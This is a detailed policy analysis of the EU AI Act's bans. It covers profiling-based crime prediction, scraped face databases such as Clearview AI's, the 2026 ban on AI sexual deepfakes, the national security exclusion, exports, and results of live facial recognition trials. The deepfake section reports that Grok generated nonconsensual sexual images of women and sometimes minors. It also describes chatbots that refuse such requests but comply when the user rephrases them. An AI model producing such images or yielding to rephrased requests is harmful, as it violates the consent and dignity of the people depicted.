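The Commission treats a map of likely burglaries as outside the ban because it assesses places, not people. It does not extend this treatment to software that uses an area's score to rate someone who lives there. A resident of a poor district could then receive a higher score because of police records about the neighbours, which counts as profiling that person.

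Under the guidelines, police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A police program that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be banned. So is a tax authority's program that searches all tax returns for possible criminals using dual nationality and number of children. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, adds in *Prohibited practices* that police may not predict riots or terrorism from facial features alone.

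The ban covers only criminal offences, so an authority may use similar profiling to look for administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations or tax irregularities. The EDPS found this exclusion unconvincing in view of EU case law, according to Statewatch, but the Commission kept it in the guidelines. The Commission added that a country cannot take an offence outside the ban just by calling it administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law and the Court of Justice can check the classification.

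Immigration and border control are outside the ban too. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaign groups, tried and failed to have them included. The EU plans to use algorithmic profiling to judge whether people applying for visas or travel permits pose a security, illegal immigration or health risk. Assessing the same people's risk of committing a crime solely from a profile would be illegal.

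One likely source of the adopted wording is a court judgment rather than lobbying. In June 2022, in a case on airline passenger data brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains, the Court of Justice required staff to review every automated match individually, using objective criteria. The Commission refers to this judgment when explaining what human assessment means. The negotiators could have taken the idea from there, or from ordinary criminal procedure, where reasonable suspicion must be based on facts.

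### Enforcement since February 2025

No authority is known to have taken action under any of these three bans. The EDPS (2025) welcomed the guidelines as detailed, but they do not bind the courts. The disputed sentence on police categorisation is among the points a judge will eventually have to decide.

People with grounds to complain will often not know it. Deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems normally have to inform the people exposed to them, but the Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes. The police also register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database, so people cannot look them up there. Someone an officer singled out because of a banned risk score would probably learn of the score only if it came up in court.

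The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) explained in March 2026 that it supervises the AI systems of EU institutions and agencies. It must also assess certain high-risk systems before those bodies use them, notably systems for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and remote identification. If the border agency Frontex wanted software to read travellers' emotions, the EDPS would have to check whether the product met the technical requirements, even though it has argued that the reason for banning such software at work also applies at borders.

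## Two bans without police exceptions: scraped face databases and sexual deepfakes

The bans on inferring traits, emotions and future crimes all allow some police uses. The ban on scraped face databases has no exception for the police, although at least one company built its business on selling them searches of such a database. In 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The only police exception to that ban is a narrow one for child abuse material. Governments and the established vendors resisted these two bans much less than they resisted the others.

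### How Clearview AI built its database

Clearview AI, an American company, uses software to copy photographs with faces in them from public web pages, including social media profiles. The software computes a template for each face and stores it with the address of the page. When an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system returns the photographs with the most similar templates and links to their source pages, which often lead to a name. A police force that buys matching software from a company like IDEMIA normally searches its own records, such as photographs of people it has arrested, whereas Clearview's database can include anyone who has appeared in a picture online.

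Clearview AI's database held more than 30 billion photographs by 2024, according to the Dutch data protection authority. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, a single search of 30 billion photographs would produce about 30,000 false matches. A system can hide most of them by showing only the closest results, but it may still show lookalikes when the person is not in the database.

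Data protection authorities had begun to act against Clearview before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU data protection law applies to it, so the authorities have had few ways to enforce their decisions. They could act more easily against its customers. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

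### How the scraping ban survived

Parliament proposed the ban on scraping, which was in neither the Commission's draft nor the governments' general approach. The police working group on AI put the ban on its agenda in March 2023. In that agenda, which Statewatch obtained, the clause covers systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images". The adopted *Article 5* uses the same words and adds only "from the internet or CCTV footage". The wording therefore changed little during Parliament's vote and the trilogues, which is unusual for Article 5.

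If the police group asked its governments for an exception, they either declined to press for one or failed to get it. The ambassadors' documents quoted by Investigate Europe show governments seeking more freedom on six subjects, not including scraping. By the final trilogue, the governments were offering Parliament the ban as part of their package.

There is no public record of an established European vendor defending scraping. In October 2023, the Security Industry Association and its partners argued against four of Parliament's bans, but not the ban on scraping. They asked governments to stand by the Council's version of Article 5, which had no scraping ban, but gave no reason for keeping scraping legal.

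IDEMIA and Thales had little reason to oppose the ban on scraped face databases. They sell matching systems to customers who already have databases, so a company that sells ready-made access to billions of faces is a competitor. Vendors need large numbers of photographs to train their algorithms, but under the Commission's guidelines the ban does not cover collections that developers use only for training and not to identify anyone.

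### What "untargeted" leaves open

The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. Collecting pictures of one suspect, or of a defined group of victims, is targeted, so it falls outside the ban. Under the Commission's guidelines, building up a general database through many small collections can still break the ban if the result is the same as with untargeted scraping.

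The distinction matters in Germany, where governments have repeatedly tried to let the police search the web by face. After a fatal knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the governing coalition proposed letting federal police compare suspects' faces with publicly accessible images online. The Bundestag, the lower house, approved this in October 2024, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, blocked the police powers. The asylum office did get a similar power to help establish applicants' identities. The coalition that took office in May 2025 included police face searches of the web in its programme, and that summer the interior ministry was drafting a new bill.

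A government can argue that such a search is targeted because it looks for one suspect. But software has to fetch pictures from the web, find the faces, compute templates and compare them with the suspect's. If it started afresh for each suspect and checked 1,000 pictures a second, it would need almost a year to get through 30 billion. The police could limit the search to a few websites, which might be lawful and sometimes useful. To search widely and quickly, they would need an index of everyone's faces prepared in advance, and the ban forbids preparing one.

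Police forces could instead pay a company that already has an index. The ban applies to AI systems that create or expand a database, and it does not mention searching a finished one. A force that searched an old, frozen database might therefore argue that the ban did not apply. The argument would be weaker for a service that keeps adding pictures, since the force would arguably be using a system that expands its database. In either case, data protection law would apply, as the Swedish police found.

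### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, began as a package to delay and simplify the Act. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 contained no new ban. That winter, thousands of people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to generate sexual images of women, and sometimes of minors, without their consent. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature after widespread criticism, according to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026).

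Spain says it proposed a ban in January. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that France, Ireland and Slovenia supported the proposal by 4 February, but that legal constraints might prevent lawmakers from putting new bans in the package. France and Spain then supplied wording for Article 5 in a Council document dated 11 February, which Stieffatre quoted in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*.

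Slovenia warned in comments to the Council of the EU against duplicating existing law. It had a point, because a 2024 directive had already made it an offence to produce sexual deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act covers the platforms that spread them. But those laws were aimed at the people who make the images and the sites that host them, while the proposal was aimed at the companies that supply the tools.

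Parliament's lead negotiators did not include a ban on nudification apps in their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. In the Council, Germany and Slovakia joined France and Spain in threatening to block the whole package unless it contained one, and the governments added the ban to their draft mandate on 10 March. Parliament followed the next day. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* gives these dates and attributes the push for a ban to a letter in which the Commission confirmed that existing law did not ban such systems. But the letter is dated 11 March, a day after the governments acted, so it can't explain their decision.

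The threat was strong because the package also postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. It was also partly a bluff, because France and Germany wanted the postponement themselves, according to Biometric Update.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council on 29 June, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July and gave companies until 2 December to comply with the ban.

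Many of those involved claimed credit for the ban. The Spanish government, in La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), presented it as its own proposal, supported by France. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said in Parliament's press release on the final vote that he was proud "this Parliament fought for the ban". The Greens/EFA group wrote in *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* that it had secured the ban during the trilogue. In *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*, written on behalf of a network of child helplines, Bas Palomares credited collective advocacy. Spain and France have the stronger claim on timing, because they had drafted wording when Parliament's lead negotiators still had none. The Greens may have improved the text in the trilogue, but Parliament and the Council both entered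 it with a ban in their positions.

### Who lobbied on the wording

No company is known to have opposed the deepfake ban in principle. On 10 April fifteen industry associations wrote in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that they "fully support" it, and asked only that it be consistent with the Commission's guidelines on the existing bans. One signatory, CCIA, had criticised Parliament's biometric bans in 2023. The statement mainly called for a quick deal and longer deadlines, which a fight over the deepfake ban would have put at risk.

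Meta's two-page paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, was more specific, calling the Council's wording "overly broad and ambiguous" and asking for Parliament's, which exempted systems with effective safety measures. The Bundestag (2026) records in its lobbying register that the German digital ministry received the paper on 26 March. An earlier version of the same entry, Bundestag's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025), lists Facebook Germany, Meta's subsidiary, as the filer. Unlike the EU's register, the German one publishes lobbyists' papers, so this demand can be dated to the day.

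Meta's paper came too late to have created the exemption. Parliament's committees had already adopted it by 19 March, when the Society for Computers and Law described it in *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). The paper might still have made Germany more willing to accept Parliament's approach in the trilogue, but AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation, was asking for much the same thing. In its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. They argued that no developer can rule out every way of getting around a filter, and that a stricter rule would endanger open-source AI.

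### What the ban covers

The adopted wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. It differs from both earlier versions.

| | France and Spain, February 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that companies may not supply | Those intended to produce the material | Any that produce it | Those intended to produce it, and those that foreseeably and repeatedly do so |
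| Adults' images covered | Sexual content or nudity that violates dignity, sexual integrity or consent | Realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, without consent | As in Parliament's text, with audio added |
| Defence for developers | None | Effective safety measures, kept up after release | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, unless the material is the system's purpose |

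The French and Spanish wording might have missed Grok, the product that prompted it, because Grok is a general assistant and xAI could have said that nude images were not its purpose. The adopted law also covers systems that produce such images in a foreseeable and reproducible way. If a chatbot refuses to undress a woman in a photograph but does so whenever the user rephrases the request, the company breaks the ban unless it has reasonable safeguards and corrects the problem when people report it. The original developer is not responsible if the images appear only after someone has substantially retrained the model.

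An app built to undress people in images would need a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown. It cannot rely on filters as a defence.

The deepfake ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexual activity, and recital 12 leaves out partial nudity that shows neither. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) describes fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, which put the subject back in the news. Such pictures would probably fall outside the ban if the lingerie covered enough. The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the definition in *Prohibited AI Practices*, a consolidated copy of the chapter, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore be subject to criminal law rather than the AI Act.

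The separate ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was legally entitled to handle the material. Under recital 13, this includes authorities that generate such material to investigate crime and developers who test whether their safeguards work. The exception leaves the police some freedom, though much less than they have under the ban on live identification.

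Enforcement may be slow for small apps. Soares reported that in June only eight countries had named an authority to enforce the Act. A Luxembourg regulator told Soares that the regulator's office could not enforce it until parliament passed a national law. The amending law, however, gives the Commission itself the power to supervise AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X.

### Does one explanation fit both bans?

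One possible explanation is that a ban passes without exceptions when no government wants the product and the main vendors do not sell it. The deepfake ban fits this fairly well. No government defended the apps, and Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens, told Soares that most AI providers "already comply with the ban". Developers of general image tools did get a defence based on safeguards, and investigators got their exception for abuse material. Both groups had a legitimate use to protect, so these exceptions support the explanation.

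The scraping ban fits this explanation less well. Swedish officers had used Clearview, the police group was worried about the ban, and the German government tried to legalise face searches of the web within months of the Act's adoption, so some authorities clearly wanted at least part of the product. Their governments may not have wanted it enough to use bargaining power on it, or may have thought that "untargeted" left them what they needed. Several authorities also considered Clearview's business already illegal under data protection law, so governments gave up little by banning it again. This last point is a rival explanation, under which the result would have been the same whatever the vendors sold.

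The explanation would be weaker if minutes showed that a government had asked for a police exception for scraping and been refused, because the ban would then have passed against that government's wishes. A private paper from IDEMIA or Thales defending scraping would weaken the part about vendors, as would evidence that xAI had fought the deepfake ban and lost.

The explanation also does not account for what happens when vendors sell a product that governments do not need. Trade associations objected to two proposed bans on such products. The ban on reading emotions at work passed with an exception, and the ban on live face recognition by private businesses did not pass.

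## What the Act leaves out: national security and exports

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security. The Act therefore does not stop an intelligence agency from building a database of scraped face images, even though its ban on these databases has no exception for the police. The Act also does not stop European companies from selling banned systems to customers outside the EU.

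Excluding a use from the Act goes much further than making an exception to a ban. Suppose police believe a bomber is heading for a railway station and want to scan faces there live. The ban on live identification has an exception for this, with conditions such as prior approval and registration of the system. If an intelligence service scans the same station for national security reasons, the Act imposes none of these conditions.

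An agency that relies on the national security exclusion also judges for itself that its purpose qualifies, whereas a court or independent authority checks whether a police search meets the conditions of an exception. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation in The Hague, warned in its March 2022 paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that governments could bring back banned systems in this way. EDRi, Access Now and five other groups supported the paper.

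### How national security left the Act

The Commission's first draft excluded only military systems. The table combines the Slovenian text quoted by ECNL with the three institutions' positions from Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023).

| Text | Excludes national security | Only if the purpose is exclusive | Applies to any type of entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No | Yes | Not stated |
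| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| General approach, December 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Adopted Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adopted national security exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it extends to private contractors. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a private operator that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency. The Act restricts neither the operator nor the agency in this use.

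The word "exclusively" mainly limits what vendors can sell without complying with the Act. A company that offers one face recognition system to both the police and the intelligence services must make it comply. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the Act does not apply when an agency takes a system sold for police work and uses it for national security.

According to the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, France insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion be "maintained at all costs", and eight other governments later supported it.

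The governments' draft already had an exemption beyond the military, though the journalists present France as seeking one. The Slovenian compromise had excluded national security a year earlier, on 29 November 2021 according to the Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of legal experts. In autumn 2022, a Czech presidency paper quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center* also treated the exclusion as settled. France was therefore defending existing wording, as the word "maintained" suggests. It may have asked Slovenia for the exclusion in 2021, but the minutes do not show this.

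The reference to any type of entity probably came from an older dispute. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces almost identical wording to 2021, when governments wanted it in a proposed law on the privacy of electronic communications. Vogiatzoglou sees that demand as a response to court rulings on telecoms data. Vendors are therefore an unlikely source of the wording, although it benefits them. Eurosmart, which commented in detail on Parliament's text in September 2023, asked for nothing on national security.

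Parliament gave way on the national security exclusion at the final trilogue. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which relies partly on media reports, accuses the Council presidency of pressing exhausted negotiators to accept compromises on security that preparatory meetings had not covered. The final terms may have surprised Parliament's negotiators, but the governments had publicly asked for the exclusion a year earlier.

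### The conflict with EU court rulings

In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on cases brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and others over laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the laws protected national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state.

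The Court disagreed, holding that the "mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not free a government from EU law. Vogiatzoglou explains that, under the ruling, EU law does not cover activities that state bodies carry out entirely by themselves, but it does apply when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. She told Maggiore and colleagues that rulings from 2020 and 2022 require governments to interpret the national security exception narrowly and to justify using it.

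The AI Act's national security exclusion does not distinguish between state bodies and companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that it may therefore contradict the Court's case law, which would take precedence over the Act. Statewatch expects litigation over what it sees as conflicts between the Act and other EU law.

Lawmakers justify the exclusion in recital 24 by citing the treaty rule on national security and the "specific nature and operational needs" of such work. The Court's ruling undercuts the first reason but may not defeat the exclusion. The judges were deciding how far an existing privacy law reached, whereas lawmakers writing the first general law on AI could choose to regulate less than the treaties allowed. A court could therefore uphold Article 2 and still require an excluded contractor to obey data protection law.

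Data protection law has its own national security exemption, but Vogiatzoglou argues that, under the Court's rulings, it covers only purely governmental activity. On that reading, if an intelligence agency runs face recognition on images that a shop or the police collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. The agency would not have to meet the AI Act's specific duties, such as registration and prior approval for live identification.

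ECNL also objected to the exclusion on practical grounds. Many of the Act's requirements concern whether a system is accurate, robust and secure, and intelligence agencies also need systems that work. Governments can reply that registration or outside inspection might reveal what their services can do. ECNL's proposal partly answered this concern, because it would have allowed national security exemptions that were strictly necessary and proportionate without excluding the whole field from the Act.

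### Police at a climate protest

Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national security concerns can now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. Suppose activists plan to block a motorway, and the police cite national security as grounds for filming them and comparing their faces live with a list of known activists.

The exclusion depends on the purpose of the surveillance, so it can apply to the police even though they are not an intelligence agency. But the Commission's guidelines treat preventing crime and threats to public security as law enforcement, which the Act covers. The Court describes national security as concerning activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism, and distinguishes these from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. The Commission adds that road safety is not a matter of national security.

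A blocked motorway would almost certainly fail this test. The ban on live identification would then apply, and the police would need a national law, prior approval and a suspected crime listed in Annex II. They might argue that the blockade was sabotage, which Annex II includes, but a court would probably want evidence of more than an obstructed road. If the police only filmed the protest and identified nobody, the ban would not apply.

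If the police had specific information that someone in the crowd was planning to blow up a power station, they could plausibly claim a national security purpose and use their ordinary face recognition system without following the Act. If they later used that system to identify marchers and prosecute them for blocking the road, the Act would apply again because their purpose would be law enforcement.

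The journalists' claim therefore overstates the law. Their concern is still reasonable, because excluded uses do not appear in the Act's registers or reports. If a police force interpreted national security too broadly, the public might learn of it only through a court case or a leak. National constitutions still protect the marchers, as the lawyer Anton Ekker pointed out, but someone has to know about the surveillance to challenge it. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, told the journalists that in most cases oversight "only kicks in after the violation has taken place".

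### Selling banned systems abroad

In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament wanted to ban EU-based companies from selling the systems listed in Article 5 to other countries. The ban would have covered remote identification and the other products on Parliament's longer list of prohibitions, such as software that infers people's religion from their faces. Parliament reasoned that practices the EU considered unacceptable at home should be "equally" unacceptable elsewhere because they did the same harm to fundamental rights.

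Neither the governments' general approach nor the adopted Act bars companies from exporting prohibited AI systems. The Act's bans on selling AI systems apply to the EU market. A company in Lyon may not sell a shop in Marseille a system that infers customers' race from their faces, but the Act does not prevent it from selling the same system to a police force outside the EU.

The main human rights argument for a bar is that people in such countries may have no independent court or data protection authority to turn to. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of IDEMIA, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to the police in Shanghai. It also reported that the Dutch company Noldus had sold emotion recognition software to universities in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities keep the Uyghur population under intense surveillance. A bar like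 Parliament's might have stopped some sales of this kind, depending on how the buyers meant to use the systems.

Eurosmart asked lawmakers to delete the bar and gave three reasons.

Eurosmart's first argument was that European vendors would lose markets to suppliers from countries with weaker rules. It said the EU market was too small to make the rest of the world follow the EU's example. A foreign police force that could not buy from a European company would probably find another supplier. But Eurosmart also implied that people in the buying countries would be better off with European products, and the Act gives little support for this. Its safeguards for high-risk systems do not generally apply to a product sold and used only outside the EU. A European vendor could include them anyway, but the Act does not require it to.

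The second objection was legal. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power. Eurosmart pointed out that the AI Act rested on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market, whereas export rules belong under Article 207, on trade policy. This is probably its best argument. The EU's main law on exporting sensitive technology, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, is based on Article 207. The adopted AI Act rests on Article 114 and, for some police uses, on Article 16, which covers data protection. Lawmakers could have tried to add a trade basis or put the export ban in a separate law, so the objection does not show that the EU should allow the exports.

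Third, Eurosmart argued that Regulation 2021/821 already controls dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). These include cyber-surveillance tools, and a recital mentions biometric data. Eurosmart preferred this approach because it lets authorities weigh the risk of each export instead of banning a whole category, which is useful when the same software might run an airport gate or track dissidents.

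However, the regulation may not cover everything Parliament wanted to bar. Its definition covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. A vendor could argue that visible street cameras with face recognition are not covert, or that it designed its software for ordinary identification. Even where the controls apply, an authority may approve the sale, whereas Parliament's bar had no provision for approval.

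### Who removed the export bar

Eurosmart's request came early enough that it could have influenced the final text. Eurosmart published its comments on 8 September 2023, three months after Parliament adopted the ban and three months before the political deal. The final text matched its request.

It is less clear whether governments independently wanted to leave out an export bar. Their general approach did not include one, but they adopted it six months before Parliament proposed the bar, so the omission does not prove that they objected. The passages that Maggiore and colleagues quote from the ambassadors' documents do not mention exports. By contrast, governments had written the national security exclusion into their draft long before the final negotiations. The omission of the export bar is therefore a better candidate for vendor influence than most of the changes to Article 5.

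The compromise on live identification is another possible explanation. Once negotiators agreed that police in the EU could use such systems under certain conditions, it became harder to argue that selling them abroad was always unacceptable. But this would not explain why negotiators also allowed exports of systems that the Act bans companies from selling in the EU, such as software for reading employees' emotions. The legal objection would explain both, and a government lawyer could have raised it without reading Eurosmart's paper.

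Neither Maggiore and colleagues' article nor ECNL's account of the final trilogue explains why the bar disappeared. Eurosmart may have persuaded a government or an MEP, but nobody is known to have said so. The negotiators' working papers could narrow this down by showing when the bar disappeared and who had objected to it.

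## The arguments for narrower bans, tested

Eurosmart opposed the export bar partly because it expected European vendors to lose business to foreign competitors. Vendors and the French government made much the same argument against the bans themselves. Four other general arguments recurred in the debate. Two of these five arguments rest on factual claims that can now be checked against police trials and a regulator's findings.

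### Banning uses instead of technologies

In its November 2022 paper, Eurosmart called biometric identification a "bare technology" that is "neither good nor bad". The Security Industry Association used almost the same words eleven months later. Both argued that harm comes from how people use a technology, so lawmakers should ban harmful uses, not the technology itself. Eurosmart compared face recognition with chemistry, nuclear technology and genetics, whose benefits it considered greater than their risks. It added that democracy depends on wealth and wealth on innovation, so banning a technology could endanger democracy. That last argument is far-fetched, because a country's prosperity would hardly change if its police did without live face recognition.

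The rest of the argument is stronger. The same matching software can unlock a phone or search a crowd, so lawmakers have no separate dangerous version to ban. But chemistry is an awkward comparison, because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much nerve agent a state may hold, even for permitted purposes such as medical research. Lawmakers restrict possession in this way when they can't count on noticing misuse in time.

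Software used by the French police shows how this problem arises with cameras. BriefCam sells a program that searches recorded footage for things such as a red car or a man with a rucksack. According to CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), a formal notice from France's data protection authority to the interior ministry, BriefCam added face recognition in a 2022 update although the ministry had not requested it. The function seems to have been active by default. Investigators thus had a tool they could not lawfully use, with little more than internal instructions to stop them. The authority told the ministry to block the function and said that a version without it, which BriefCam now offers, would be better.

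An inspector can check what a program can do before anyone misuses it, but checking a user's intentions is much harder. Eurosmart seems to have recognised this, since its proposal to cap the size of watchlists in the software would have regulated what the product could do.

The adopted Article 5 mostly bans uses of AI. The Commission chose this structure in 2021, before either association wrote, so neither had to persuade anyone to adopt it. The clearest departure from it came in 2026, when lawmakers extended the ban on sexual deepfakes to systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, even if the maker intended another purpose.

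Eurosmart was also surprised that critics singled out facial recognition, since phones and search engines track people too and mostly belong to companies outside the EU. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but people can leave a phone at home to avoid being tracked, which they can't do with their face.

### Abducted children and terrorists

Ursula von der Leyen defended the police exceptions in 2021 by citing missing children and an imminent terrorist attack, and governments and Eurosmart used similar cases. Hardly anyone disputes that finding one person quickly can sometimes prevent a terrible harm. But the argument also depends on live recognition finding that person when other methods would not, and on the law being able to confine the technology to such emergencies.

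Critics doubt that police facial recognition can be confined to emergencies. Police need cameras, software and trained staff before an emergency happens, and once they have paid for them they have an incentive to use them on ordinary cases. In Britain, police scanned 8.6 million faces in one year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police first used the technology at a protest in May 2026.

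But Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition, whereas the AI Act requires a national law, a listed purpose and approval for each use. British experience is therefore better evidence for strict conditions than for a complete ban. Mobilio, a constitutional lawyer, similarly argues in *Your face is not new to me* (2023) that lawmakers should reject the technology outright only if no conditions can make it compatible with constitutional values.

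### What live recognition has found

It is easier to test whether live recognition finds people. The Metropolitan Police reports its London results in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and those of a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, London, in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Statewatch cites the figures for Essex. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) relays a Guardian report on Western Australia, and *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) covers a trial by the British rail police.

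| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3 | 10 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | Under 4 | 1 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 0.5 | Not given |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 0.9 | 9 |
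| London railway stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | None directly from the technology | 0 | 1 |

These systems rarely pick out the wrong person. In London, about one passer-by in 300,000 set off a false alert. If the rate were one in 1,000, false alerts would far outnumber correct ones. Police there say they have never arrested anyone because of a false alert. They say they spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

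The error rate depends on what the police divide by. Western Australia's force reported a rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned, though Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. The share of alerts that are wrong is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. The force also reported 122 arrests, encounters with 146 registered sex offenders and ten people found for welfare checks. If those are all different people, about 3% of the alerts were wrong, which is still low.

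Eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force says the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether this is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason to keep checking.

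The arrest figures are harder to interpret because they don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, or how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway. Crime in Croydon fell by 10.5%, but this compares the area before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. When Statewatch asked for information on the pilot, the force referred it to an annual report due around October 2026.

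Most of these arrests would not help defend the EU's exceptions either. British police mainly look for people wanted by the courts or breaking court orders. The Metropolitan Police's showcase arrests include those of a sex offender who had used a private browser against a court order and a man wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. Neither offence is on the Act's list of 16 crimes. Some other suspects were wanted for rape, which is on the list. The ten welfare checks in Australia are the closest any of these forces came to a search for a missing person.

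The trials therefore show that live recognition can work for routine policing, a use the Act does not permit, but they leave its value in emergencies largely untested. A search for one abducted child would probably produce few false alerts. But the child would have to pass a camera, and the railway trial shows that a wanted person may easily not do so. That trial, which cost £320,000 in total, had scanned more than 330,000 faces without a correct alert, according to interim figures in Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

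A defender can reply that even a small chance is worth taking when a child's life is at stake. That is reasonable if the police use the cameras only in such cases. But the adopted list of crimes goes well beyond them. It includes environmental crime, and several governments wanted a longer list.

### Whether existing law was enough

Eurosmart argued that police in the EU were very unlikely to turn live recognition into mass surveillance, because member states have independent courts where citizens can challenge unlawful decisions. The Security Industry Association said that data protection law already restrained private users. This is a good reason against new bans only if existing law forbids the abuse, someone discovers it, and the authorities can stop it.

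Two cases described by Mobilio support the associations. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority found that Sari Real Time, a live face recognition system developed for the interior ministry but not yet in use, had no adequate legal basis. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The ruling had limited effect, as British forces have greatly expanded live recognition since then. London's Metropolitan Police celebrates a more recent judgment in its favour in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

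In both cases the authorities or a claimant knew about the system, but in France they did not. Police there had used BriefCam's software since 2015 without first sending the data protection authority, the CNIL, the declaration of compliance that the law required. The national police sent theirs on 14 December 2023, eight years late and a month after the investigative newspaper Disclose revealed the software's use. The CNIL thought officers had probably also neglected other rules, such as the requirement that a magistrate approve the software in each case.

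The gendarmerie, France's other national police force, suspended the software three days after the story came out, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The regulator did not issue its formal notice for another year.

The regulator found less illegal face recognition than the newspaper's story had suggested. CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo* (2024) reported no live use and only one search of recorded images, which a gendarmerie unit had run during the riots of summer 2023. The unit said that the function only compared appearances, since it also accepted a photograph of someone from behind, but the regulator still held the search illegal. There may have been other searches, because the unit had removed its equipment two months before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors also checked eight towns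 and found no face recognition, but sent notices to six over other failings, such as using software to spot offences in the street.

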